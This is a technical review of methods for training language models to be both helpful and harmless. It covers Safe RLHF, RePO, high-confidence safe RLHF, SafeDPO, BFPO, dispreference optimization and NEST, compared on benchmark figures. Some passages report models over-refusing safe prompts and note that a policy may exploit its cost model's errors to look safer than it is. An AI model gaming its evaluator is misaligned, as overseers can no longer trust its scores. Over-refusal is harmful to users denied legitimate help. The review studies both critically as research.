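Dai and colleagues named their trained models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3, one for each round. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, public prompts left out of training and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming.

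Helpfulness improved as well. Human judges and GPT-4 compared the models' answers in pairs, and the team converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. In the human comparisons, Beaver-v3 led Alpaca-7B by 364 points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness, which predicts winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. In GPT-4's comparisons, it led by 245 and 268 points. The third round mainly raised the reward while most costs stayed below zero, as expected from a multiplier that falls once the limit is met.

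After the first round, Beaver-v1 still gave some partly harmful answers. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, it refused in its opening and closing sentences but recommended weapons in between. Dai and colleagues regard such answers as an intermediate stage in improving helpfulness and harmlessness together. Beaver-v3 refused throughout its answer to the same question.

Harmful answers fell sharply, but we can't attribute the whole drop to the zero point, because the prompts, the preference data, the reward and cost models, and the limit all changed between rounds. The final figure also covers only single answers by a 7B model from 2023 to known kinds of prompt, so it doesn't predict how well a current assistant would resist new attacks.

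### Fixed weights on cost

Dai and colleagues trained policies on $R(y) - \nu\, C(y)$ with the weight $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's. The lowest two weights and the highest three improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

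All these runs used the same kind of cost model, trained with the safety labels, so they test whether the weight should change during training, not whether the labels matter. Part of the difference could also come from scaling. As written, the fixed-weight score is not divided by $1+\nu$, so at a weight of 100 the cost term would overwhelm the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

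In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value favours the same policy, provided the scores are scaled in the same way. The main advantage of updating the multiplier is therefore finding a suitable weight during training, without a separate run for each candidate. These updates require a signal that the current policy is too harmful, which the safety labels provide through the zero point. Dai and colleagues note that their method reduces to a fixed weight if the cost model cannot classify answers and the multiplier is not updated.

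### Separate and single preferences

Dai and colleagues also used ordinary RLHF to train a policy on crowdworkers' single overall preferences between first-round answers. This improved helpfulness notably, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

Ji and colleagues repeated this comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF with three starting models. They used ordinary RLHF for the single preferences and Safe RLHF for the separate ones. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of its starting model.

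| Starting model | Quality | Single preference, PKU-SafeRLHF | Separate preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF | Separate preferences, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Helpfulness | 81.4% | 87.3% | 76.8% |
| | Harmlessness | 86.1% | 86.5% | 83.7% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Helpfulness | 84.3% | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| | Harmlessness | 88.6% | 94.0% | 63.8% |
| Alpaca3-8B | Helpfulness | 82.5% | 87.8% | 74.9% |
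| | Harmlessness | 86.8% | 92.5% | 77.1% |

Separate preferences did better than single preferences in all six rows on PKU-SafeRLHF, although the gain in harmlessness for Alpaca-7B was only 0.4 points. Models trained on single preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF beat models trained on separate preferences from BeaverTails in every row, so the dataset mattered at least as much as whether the preferences were single or separate.

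These results don't isolate the effect of the safety labels, because the separate-preference runs also add a second preference per pair, a second model and an adjustable weight on cost. A direct test would fit the cost model to the same pairs with and without the label terms, then train a policy against each version while the multiplier adjusts. The earlier comparison between the full cost model and a safety classifier doesn't measure the labels' effect either, because it removed the preferences and kept the labels.

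### How an average can hide harm

Suppose a policy gives ten answers, nine with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10. The average is −0.8, so the policy meets a limit of zero and the multiplier falls, although one answer is seriously harmful. This batch would fail a limit of −3, but nine answers at −5 and one at +10 would pass, because they average −3.5. Under either limit, the policy can also lower the average by making safe answers safer, for example by adding legal advice to a refusal, which doesn't make the tenth answer any less harmful.

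The mix of prompts has a similar effect. Safe RLHF's training prompts included some unrelated to safety. If answers to cooking questions have costs well below zero, adding more of those questions lowers the average cost even if the answers about spying stay the same.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and tested whether it occurs in training. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers had costs above zero. Safe RLHF made little progress on these prompts. Across five runs, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training. Nothing pushed the multiplier up, because the policy had met the limit on average cost from the start.

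### Penalizing only the harmful answers

As a remedy, Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces each cost in the penalty with $\max(C(y), 0)$. An unsafe answer keeps its full cost, and a safe answer counts as zero however negative its cost is. In the batch with nine answers at −2 and one at +10, the average penalty is now +1. Extra refusals can't make it negative, and it reaches zero only if the harmful answer is removed.

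In practice, Safe RLHF trains the policy on helpfulness alone for answers in each batch whose cost is at or below zero, and on the combination of reward and cost for answers whose cost is above zero. The weight on cost rises with the average penalty and never falls, up to a cap of 15 for Alpaca-7B. At the step size of 0.1 used for this model, the batch above would raise the weight by 0.1. Without a cap, the weight would keep growing, because a language model gives some small probability to almost any text and so the average penalty never quite reaches zero.

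RePO preserves the ranking of two harmful answers, so the hidden app at 5.4 still incurs a larger penalty than the borrowed phone at 2.5. It drops the ranking only among safe answers, where a bare refusal and a refusal with advice both incur no penalty. RePO also depends more than Safe RLHF on where zero lies. If the cost model wrongly scores the phone answer at −0.1, Safe RLHF still pushes the policy towards answers with lower costs, whereas RePO treats the answer as acceptable and trains the policy for helpfulness.

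Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on Alpaca-7B and on Llama 3.2-3B, a smaller and newer Meta model that they had first trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Answers with cost at or below zero | Answers GPT-4o judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
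| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF result for Llama 3.2-3B shows averaging over harms most clearly. The model's average cost of −6.92 would meet even a limit of −3, yet almost a quarter of its answers have costs above zero. RePO also kept more helpfulness. It raised the average reward by 1.01 for Alpaca-7B and 0.16 for Llama 3.2-3B, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71 and 1.20.

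Peng and colleagues describe the comparison as an ablation that isolates the new penalty, but other things differed too. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF model was the released Beaver-v1, which Dai and colleagues had trained with their own settings. For Llama 3.2-3B, RePO's learning rate was two and a half times Safe RLHF's. The costs also come from the same cost model that guided training, so a policy that has learned to exploit that model's errors looks safer than it is. GPT-4o rated answers to a different mix of prompts and found RePO safer by more than 20 points on both models, which makes the direction of the result credible. However, it also rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe, far more than the cost model did.

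### A guarantee about the average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness. Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from the answers it samples during training, so a policy can appear to meet the limit by luck and exceed it on new prompts. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training and uses them for a final test. The developer has the finished policy answer these $m$ prompts, then computes the average cost $\bar{C}$ and the standard deviation $s$, and accepts the policy only if

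$$\bar{C} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1} \;\le\; b$$

The second term is a safety margin from Student's t-test, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. If the policy fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can go back to the earlier model. With $\delta = 0.1$, the procedure returns a policy whose true average exceeds the limit at most 10% of the time. This guarantee assumes the test sample is large enough for its average to be roughly normally distributed, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that the guarantee can weaken if users rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

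The guarantee applies to the average, not to each answer. A policy that gives nine answers at −2 for every one at +10 averages −0.8, with a standard deviation of 3.6. With 4,000 test prompts, the margin is 0.07 and the upper bound is −0.73, so the policy passes even though a tenth of its answers are seriously harmful. More test prompts would shrink the margin and make it easier for this policy to pass.

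The training stage is stricter because the team adds a larger multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, to make the policy more likely to pass the test later. With the team's coefficients and a batch of 32 answers, this would add about 3.5. That would put the nine-and-one policy well over the limit, so training would continue to penalize it. Penalizing the spread discourages rare, very harmful answers that a limit on the average alone would allow. But the standard deviation also grows when a few answers are exceptionally safe, so this method is less precise than penalizing only costs above zero.

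In 30 trials with the small model Qwen2-1.5B and a cost limit of zero, the procedure never returned a policy whose average cost on a large held-out set was over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be about 4%, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects bad candidates.

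The team then tested stricter limits on Llama 3.2-3B, once each. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. GPT-4o-mini compared the two methods' answers to 100 unseen prompts. For harmlessness, the new method won 46 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 25, a modest lead on a small sample. For helpfulness, it won 55 to 30.

### What zero means without labels

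Chittepu and colleagues fitted their cost model to harmlessness preferences alone, without the label terms, which in their view artificially inflate the costs of harmful answers and deflate those of harmless ones. But they kept zero as the threshold, both for the limit in the 30 trials and for deciding whether a single answer is safe. Preferences alone don't determine where zero falls, so something else must set it.

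The zero point in Chittepu and colleagues' cost model may come from the penalty on squared costs. They used the Safe RLHF settings except where they state otherwise, and those settings include this penalty in the later rounds. Adding a constant to every cost doesn't change how well the model fits the preferences, but the penalty is smallest when the costs average zero over the training answers. Zero then marks roughly the average harmfulness of the training data. In BeaverTails, the source of their preferences, more than half of the answers are labeled unsafe. Without the penalty, zero would depend on the network's random starting weights and the course of training.

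An average cost below zero would therefore mean that the policy's answers are milder than a typical answer in the training data. For the flatmate question, a policy that always suggested the borrowed phone could have an average cost of −2 and pass the final test with high confidence. The test would be statistically sound, but it would show only that the answers were milder than typical, not that they were safe. The finding that 97% to 99% of the new method's answers were safe has the same problem, because answers were classified as safe using this cost model's zero point.

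The trained policies may still be much safer than their starting models. BeaverTails contains many mixed pairs, which teach the cost model to score refusals below harmful answers, and GPT-4o-mini clearly preferred the trained models to the starting ones. The comparison with Safe RLHF is fair in one respect, since both methods used the same cost model, but for the same reason it can't show what the labels add. Both policies were trained against a zero point that wasn't set by annotators' labels, so the "Safe RLHF" in this study lacked the labels that make its limit meaningful.

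A developer could recover a threshold afterwards by scoring a sample of labelled answers and finding the cost that best separates safe from unsafe. This would need far fewer labels than training does, but it would work only if one threshold suits every prompt. Training on preferences alone does not ensure that, because each preference compares answers to the same prompt. A refusal on one prompt could have the same cost of −2 as the borrowed phone answer on another.

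## Training on the labels without a cost model

A developer can use safety labels without fitting a cost model by using them to choose which pairs DPO trains on and which answer in each pair counts as preferred. Most pairs are easy to order. A safe answer ranks above an unsafe one, and the more helpful of two safe answers ranks first. Methods differ in how they handle pairs in which both answers are harmful.

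The simplest treatment is to discard pairs in which both answers are harmful, as *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does. A baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) keeps them and prefers the less harmful answer, a rule called "safe-first". *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, or BFPO (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024), prefers the less helpful answer instead. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) discards the preferred answer and trains only against the rejected one. NEST, the method in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), samples many more answers to the prompt in search of a safe one.

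| Method | Judgements it uses | Treatment of the flatmate pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | Helpfulness | Prefers the hidden app |
| DPO on harmlessness preferences | Harmlessness | Prefers the borrowed phone |
| SafeDPO | Helpfulness, safety labels | Discards the pair |
| Safe-first rule | Helpfulness, harmlessness, safety labels | Prefers the borrowed phone, as less harmful |
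| BFPO | Helpfulness, safety labels | Prefers the borrowed phone, as less helpful |
| Distributional dispreference optimization | The rejected answer only | Trains against the hidden app and ignores the phone |
| NEST | Scores from a reward model and a cost model | Sets a safe answer against the most harmful one, or skips the prompt |

### How SafeDPO sorts the pairs

SafeDPO starts from helpfulness preferences and changes the dataset before training. If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so "hidden app preferred to refusal" becomes "refusal preferred to hidden app". If both are unsafe, SafeDPO removes the pair. It then runs ordinary DPO on the remaining pairs.

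Kim and colleagues derive this rule from the strict goal that Dai and colleagues had relaxed for Safe RLHF, in which the policy may never give an answer with a cost above zero. They build the ban into the reward:

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\ -\infty & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the helpfulness reward. The optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r_c/\beta}$, which is zero for every unsafe answer, so it divides all its probability among the safe answers according to how helpful they are. In the three-answer flatmate example, it always refuses.

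Nobody can compute $r_c$ directly, but the labels show how it would order most pairs. If both answers are safe, they keep their helpfulness rewards, so the annotator's preference stands. When only one answer is safe, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a 100% chance of winning, so SafeDPO swaps the pair if the annotator preferred the unsafe one.

The derivation assumes that the starting model answers every prompt safely with at least some fixed probability $\delta$. Kim and colleagues call this mild, since a refusal is always possible. Their proof replaces minus infinity with a finite penalty $C$ on unsafe answers and shows that the chance of an unsafe answer falls below $\varepsilon$ once

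$$C \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest helpfulness rewards. Take the earlier rewards of 2 for the app, 1 for the phone and −1 for the refusal, with $\beta = 1$. To get harmful answers below 1% when the model starts out refusing 10% of the time, a penalty of 9.8 is enough. If it starts out refusing once in ten thousand answers, the penalty only has to rise to 16.8.

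The theory therefore holds even when safe answers are very rare, but a dataset may not contain any. If a model refuses a prompt once in ten thousand samples, a developer who samples a handful of answers will almost never draw a refusal. SafeDPO would then discard every pair for that prompt.

### Two rewards of minus infinity

When both answers in a pair are harmful, the proof gives each a reward of minus infinity, so the difference between their rewards, which the Bradley-Terry model needs, is undefined. In their appendix, Kim and colleagues place such pairs outside the preference data that $r_c$ would generate. The pairs then have no weight in the ideal objective, and discarding them does not change it.

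This is closer to a stipulation than a derivation. According to the paper, the two answers in a pair come from the starting model, which can easily write two harmful answers. Unlike minus infinity, a finite penalty also gives a definite result. With a penalty of $C$, the app's reward is $2 - C$ and the phone's is $1 - C$. The difference is 1 for any $C$, so the objective still gives the app a 73% chance of being preferred. At $C = 10$, the optimal policy gives a harmful answer in only 0.6% of cases, but it recommends the app 3.4 times as often as the phone. A larger penalty would reduce the 0.6% without changing the ratio.

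None of this affects the main result, because the order of two answers that both end up with zero probability does not change the optimal policy. But this also means the theory allows a developer to discard both-harmful pairs without requiring it. The developer could instead keep them and rank the phone first, and the optimal policy would be the same. The choice matters only for a model that has not reached the optimal policy and still gives some harmful answers, which may be true of every trained model in these experiments.

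### The safety margin

SafeDPO has one extra setting, a margin $\Delta$ that applies only to mixed pairs. It changes the loss on those pairs from DPO's $-\log\sigma(g)$ to $-\log\sigma(g - \Delta)$, where $g$ is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which the odds of the safe answer against the unsafe one have grown since the start of training.

The margin controls how long the updates stay strong. The strength of each update is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta - g)$. Without a margin, this factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as $g$ grows. Kim and colleagues used $\Delta = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$ in their main comparison, so the factor starts at almost exactly 1 and falls to 0.5 only when $g$ reaches 10. The odds of the safe answer would have to grow by a factor of $e^{100}$ to reach that point, so in practice the updates stay near full strength throughout training.

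Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the optimal policy unchanged, since that policy already gives unsafe answers zero probability. In their experiments, the share of safe answers stayed high for margins from 0 to 20. At a margin of 50, the model became less helpful, which they attribute to updates that suppress the unsafe answer so strongly that the model's text degenerates.

### SafeDPO against its baselines

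Kim and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a version of the dataset with about 27,000 training pairs. They first fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on it to get a common starting model. The baselines were Safe RLHF and three versions of DPO, which were trained on helpfulness preferences, on harmlessness preferences, and on helpfulness preferences after removing every pair whose preferred answer was unsafe.

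The table shows results from two tests. In the first, the unified Safe RLHF cost model scored answers to PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, and a reward model scored their helpfulness on a scale where the starting model scores 0 and DPO on helpfulness scores 10. The second test was XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the XSTest answers.

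| Method | Cost at or below zero | Helpfulness | XSTest: safe answers to unsafe prompts | XSTest: safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness | 38.6% | 10.0 | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, unsafe-preferred pairs removed | 50.5% | 9.0 | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 76.8% | 1.0 | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | not tabulated | not tabulated | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 97.2% | 4.9 | 100% | 12.4% |

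Removing every pair whose preferred answer is unsafe raised the share of safe answers only from 45% in the starting model to 49%, as scored by an earlier Beaver cost model. Like SafeDPO, this filter drops pairs in which both answers are harmful. But it also drops the mixed pairs in which the harmful answer was preferred, which SafeDPO would have swapped to train the model to prefer the safe answer over an attractive harmful one.

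DPO on harmlessness preferences, with every both-harmful pair kept in the data, raised the share of safe answers from 45% to 73% on the same scorer. So training on both-harmful pairs does not stop a model from becoming much safer when the data also contains mixed pairs.

SafeDPO gave more safe answers than any other method but also refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, about four times as many as Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute these refusals to the strict ban on unsafe answers, which makes the model cautious when a harmless question resembles a harmful one. The large margin could also contribute, because none of the baselines in this test had one.

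Five human annotators also judged answers to 100 of the test questions. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's, a difference too small to show that either method is safer. Both methods' answers were helpful about half the time. The starting model's answers were helpful 87% of the time and safe 43% of the time, which is expected because the annotators were told to disregard harm when judging helpfulness. SafeDPO thus roughly matched Safe RLHF on human-judged safety without using a reward model, a cost model or any sampling during training.

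### Keeping the pair and ranking the harms

The safe-first rule agrees with SafeDPO on every pair that contains a safe answer. Liang and colleagues say the rule considers helpfulness only when both answers are safe, and harmlessness otherwise, so a both-harmful pair enters training with the borrowed-phone answer preferred. The formula in their appendix is less clear. It applies the harmlessness preference "if either answer is safe", which covers only mixed pairs, but the word "otherwise" is printed next to that condition. The main text makes the intended meaning clear, but someone who coded the printed condition literally would leave both-harmful pairs with no preferred answer.

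BFPO reaches the same order for the flatmate pair by a different route, and it never looks at harmlessness preferences. For each pair it computes a target from the two safety labels:

$$t = \tfrac{3}{2}\, I_{\text{more helpful}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{\text{less helpful}} - \alpha$$

where $I$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. A positive target means that the more helpful answer should gain on the other, and a negative target means that it should lose ground. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value in the experiments, the four possibilities are:

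| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target | Which answer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 | The safe one |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | The more helpful one |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | The less helpful one |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 | The safe one |

Training minimizes the squared difference between $t/\tau$ and the change in the log odds between the two answers, where $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. This loss has a definite stopping point, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap. At $\tau = 1$, the target of −0.5 would multiply the odds of the app against the phone by 0.61, from 1.25 to 0.76. The main experiments used $\tau = 0.01$, which makes the target change in log odds 100 times larger.

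The paper's wording on $\alpha$ is misleading. It recommends negative values to move the both-harmful target away from zero, but a negative $\alpha$ in this formula makes the target positive and puts the hidden app first. The rest of the paper supports the order in the table. A diagram in the 2025 conference version of *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* ranks a detailed harmful answer ("hateful") below an unhelpful harmful one ("neutral"), and training recovered that order in a toy experiment with four answers.

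When both answers are harmful, BFPO uses helpfulness as a proxy for harm. That works for the flatmate pair and for the two answers about the government database, but it fails if the less helpful answer does more damage. Suppose one answer recommended an app that doesn't copy messages but fills the flatmate's phone with malware. BFPO would rank it above the answer about borrowing the phone. PKU-SafeRLHF records preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer could count how often the proxy fails before relying on it. The rule is most useful for datasets that have safety labels and helpfulness preferences but no ranking by harm.

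A run with $\alpha = 0$ comes closest to measuring what these pairs contribute. It sets the both-harmful target to zero, which trains the model to leave the two answers' odds unchanged. The share of harmless answers to harmful prompts fell from 95.2% to 92.9%. But changing $\alpha$ moves every target. It also halves the push against an unsafe answer that annotators found more helpful than a safe one, and that could explain the whole drop.

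Liang and colleagues compared both rules with Safe RLHF and with their own method. That method trains separate models on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, and on the same preferences reversed. Subtracting each reversed model's parameters from its counterpart's gives two "preference vectors", which a developer adds to the base model in any proportion. A both-harmful pair pulls the helpfulness vector towards the app and the harmlessness vector towards the phone, and the proportions determine which pull is stronger. These are the results for Llama 3.1-8B:

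| Method | Average cost | GPT-4o harmlessness score (1 to 10) | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFPO | 1.59 | 5.9 | 6.5% |
| Safe-first rule | 0.45 | 6.5 | 6.7% |
| Preference vectors | −3.25 | 8.0 | 10.1% |
| Safe RLHF | −5.44 | 8.4 | 21.2% |

The safe-first rule beat BFPO on both measures of harm for all three models the team tested. This is mild evidence for ranking harmful answers by harmlessness, but the comparison doesn't isolate that choice. The two rules order pairs differently only when both answers are harmful and the milder one is also more helpful. However, they also differ in how strongly they train the model on each kind of pair, and Liang and colleagues had rewritten BFPO's loss in the form of DPO.

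### Learning only from the rejected answer

Duan and colleagues worry that the preferred answer in a harmlessness dataset may itself be harmful. DPO raises that answer's probability relative to the rejected one, so it can reinforce the harm. They therefore drop all the preferred answers and keep the rejected ones, because they think people recognize a bad answer more reliably than a good one.

Dropping them from the DPO loss leaves a loss that falls only as the rejected answer becomes less likely. Nothing then determines where the lost probability goes, and Duan and colleagues warn that the model can become useless, a failure they call catastrophic unlearning. Distributional dispreference optimization fills the gap with answers that the model writes itself. For each rejected answer $y_h$, the developer samples $K$ answers from versions of the policy at different stages of training. For sample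 $i$, let $u_i$ be the log of the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under a more harmful reference model, such as the original one. Let $v$ be the same quantity for $y_h$, but with a less harmful reference, such as the policy from the previous round. Training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{u_1 + \dots + u_K}{K} \;-\; \alpha\, v\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a weight on the rejected answer, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in BFPO. The loss compares the rejected answer with the average of the $K$ samples, so one harmful sample has little influence if the others are acceptable.

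For the flatmate pair, this method makes the hidden-app answer less likely and leaves out the borrowed-phone answer, so it doesn't endorse it. But it uses the model's own samples in place of the preferred answer. If the model helps the user spy 90% of the time, nine out of ten samples will on average be harmful, and averaging over them can't remove a harm that most of them share. Duan and colleagues reduce this risk by adding moral instructions to some of the prompts they sample from, so that the samples are better than the model's usual answers.

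The loss also does not use safety labels. When both answers in a pair are safe, the rejected one might be a plain refusal, and training would make the model less likely to give it, as if it were harmful. A developer with labels could remove those pairs before training.

The team trained Alpaca on about 14,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with one pair each, and reports that its answers were less harmful and more informative than those of models trained with DPO and several of its variants. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, one of the baselines, lowered Alpaca's harmfulness score from 1.36 to −0.35, which suggests that those answers have some value. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 38.6 to 33.2.

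### Discarding against keeping

Discarding pairs in which both answers are harmful avoids teaching the model that a harmful answer is good, but it removes the most data from the prompts the model handles worst. If a model answers a prompt harmfully half the time, a quarter of its pairs are both-harmful and half are mixed, with one harmful answer and one safe one. If it does so 95% of the time, nine pairs in ten are both-harmful and fewer than one in ten is mixed. A developer who discards the both-harmful pairs is left with about five times as many mixed pairs for the first prompt as for the second, which needs them more.

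SafeDPO's results put a rough upper limit on the damage. The test prompts come from the same dataset as the training prompts, so they include some with two harmful answers in the dataset. Only 2.8% of SafeDPO's answers had a cost above zero. Suppose 40% of the test prompts were of this kind, in line with the earlier estimate for PKU-SafeRLHF. Even if every failure fell on those prompts, the model would have failed on just 7% of them. Human annotators were stricter and judged 5.7% of the answers unsafe, which would raise the figure to 14%. The model seems to have applied what it learned from mixed pairs on other prompts to these prompts, at least when the requests were of a familiar kind.

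None of Kim and colleagues' runs was designed to isolate the effect of discarding both-harmful pairs, but two runs in their appendix, where they also added the margin of 10 to the baselines, come close. In DPO on helpfulness preferences, the margin has the opposite sign for mixed pairs in which the unsafe answer is preferred, so the loss $-\log\sigma(g + 10)$ starts near zero and those pairs hardly affect training. This run therefore differs from the one without unsafe-preferred pairs mainly because it includes both-harmful pairs, with the more helpful answer ranked first. The share of safe answers was 51.6% with the both-harmful pairs and 62.1% without them. The second run also had less data and so fewer training steps, but a gap of ten points is good evidence that discarding both-harmful pairs is better than ranking them by helpfulness.

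It is harder to tell whether this is better than ranking them by harmlessness. DPO on harmlessness preferences with the same margin produced 93.9% safe answers, compared with SafeDPO's 97.2%. Both methods put the safe answer first in every mixed pair, but they differ on both-harmful pairs and on pairs of safe answers, which SafeDPO ranks by helpfulness. Either difference could explain the gap. Training SafeDPO and the safe-first rule on the same data with the same margin would test this directly, since they differ only on both-harmful pairs. Neither paper uses the other's rule as a baseline.

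These percentages also don't measure a shift from the app to the phone, which is the main benefit of keeping the pairs. A fair test would report how severe the unsafe answers are as well as how many there are.

Some evidence supports keeping the prompts a model fails on, whatever one does with the pairs. Zhang and colleagues had an already trained assistant, Zephyr-7B, answer 9,000 harmful prompts twice each. They kept only the prompts that drew harmful answers, about 1,500 of them, and had automated models label and rank the answers. Training on this set with BFPO raised the share of harmless answers from 62.9% to 88.8%, while DPO on the same data reached 74.4%. The set includes pairs with one harmful answer and pairs with two, and the paper does not separate their effects.

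### Putting a safe answer into the pair

A developer who wants to keep a difficult prompt without endorsing a harmful answer can find or write a safe answer for it. Adding a safe answer to the flatmate prompt would create a mixed pair, the kind that kept refusals from becoming less common in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

NEST finds the safe answer by sampling 50 answers to each prompt from the current model and scoring each for helpfulness and harm with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The method needs a cost model to build the pairs, though not to train the policy. The preferred answer is the safe one with the lowest product of reward and cost, and the rejected answer is the answer with the highest cost. For example, a refusal that suggests talking to the flatmate might have a reward of 2 and a cost of −3, which gives −6. A bare refusal with a reward of −1 and a cost of −5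 gives +5, so the more useful refusal is preferred.

If none of the 50 answers is safe, NEST skips the prompt. How often that happens depends on how rare safe answers are:

| Chance that one answer is safe | No safe answer in 2 samples | No safe answer in 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 98% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 95% |

A large pool therefore rescues most moderately difficult prompts and still loses the hardest.

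To lose less data, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues raise the limit for a safe answer from zero to a small positive cost. This weakens the guarantee that the preferred answer is acceptable. It also means that the selection rule, as printed, can choose a harmful answer over a plain refusal when the pool has no answer that is both safe and helpful. For example, an unhelpful, slightly harmful answer with a reward of −3 and a cost of 0.5 has a product of −1.5. The rule prefers the lower product, so it chooses this answer over a bare refusal with a product of +5.

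The team used 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts to compare NEST with DPO on the dataset's own pairs of safe and unsafe answers. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers 66.3% of the time with DPO and 58.1% with NEST. For Vicuna-7B the rates were 7.6% and 3.5%, and for Mistral-7B they were below 0.2% with both methods. These gains are modest. Because the DPO pairs already contained safe answers, the experiment tests whether a safe answer sampled from the model works better than one from the dataset. It does not measure the benefit of turning a both-harmful pair into a mixed one.

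Writing a safe answer removes the dependence on luck, but the safe behaviour a model learns from the obvious choice, a stock refusal, may not survive further training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on written answers instead of preference pairs. They asked a chat model to analyse how and why each request was harmful, and used its replies as the training answers. Unlike a stock refusal, each reply was specific to its request. They trained Llama-3-8B on 1,000 harmful prompts and 9,000 ordinary ones, then on 10,000 ordinary instructions to see whether the safe behaviour lasted.

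| Safe answers used in training | Harmful answers at first | Harmful answers after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| The chat model's usual replies | 37.7% | 68.7% |
| Replies that analyse the harm | 35.1% | 60.6% |

All three versions lost much of their safety, but the one trained on stock refusals lost the most. If the same holds for preference pairs, the better answer to pair with the one about the hidden app is a refusal that explains the invasion of privacy and suggests talking to the flatmate. A person or a classifier still has to confirm that the new answer is safe, since a reply that explains why a request is harmful could reveal something useful to the user. The team checked samples of the replies by category of harm rather than assuming they were safe.

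### Scoring each answer by itself

Training can also work without pairs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains models with a reward for each answer. The model first learns to reason about written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to the severity of the violation and rewards helpfulness, which can be direct (doing what the user asked) or indirect (offering a safe alternative).

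Such a reward penalizes the hidden-app answer more than the borrowed-phone answer, and it gives credit for indirect help to a refusal that suggests talking to the flatmate. The size of the penalty ranks the two harmful answers, and the penalty itself marks both as unacceptable, so the developer has no both-harmful pair to keep or discard. Safe RLHF gets the same combination from preferences and labels. Here, however, the ranking depends on how well a grader can judge the severity of one answer at a time, without a direct comparison. A scale as coarse as PKU-SafeRLHF's three severity levels would leave many ties.

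OpenAI reports that the method made models safer on dual-use prompts, where the same information can serve harmless or harmful ends, and that the remaining failures were less severe. The models also became substantially more helpful, as they gave partial answers without actionable detail instead of flat refusals. OpenAI found these results both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier model o3. The controlled experiments are better evidence of the reward's effect, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much besides their safety training.
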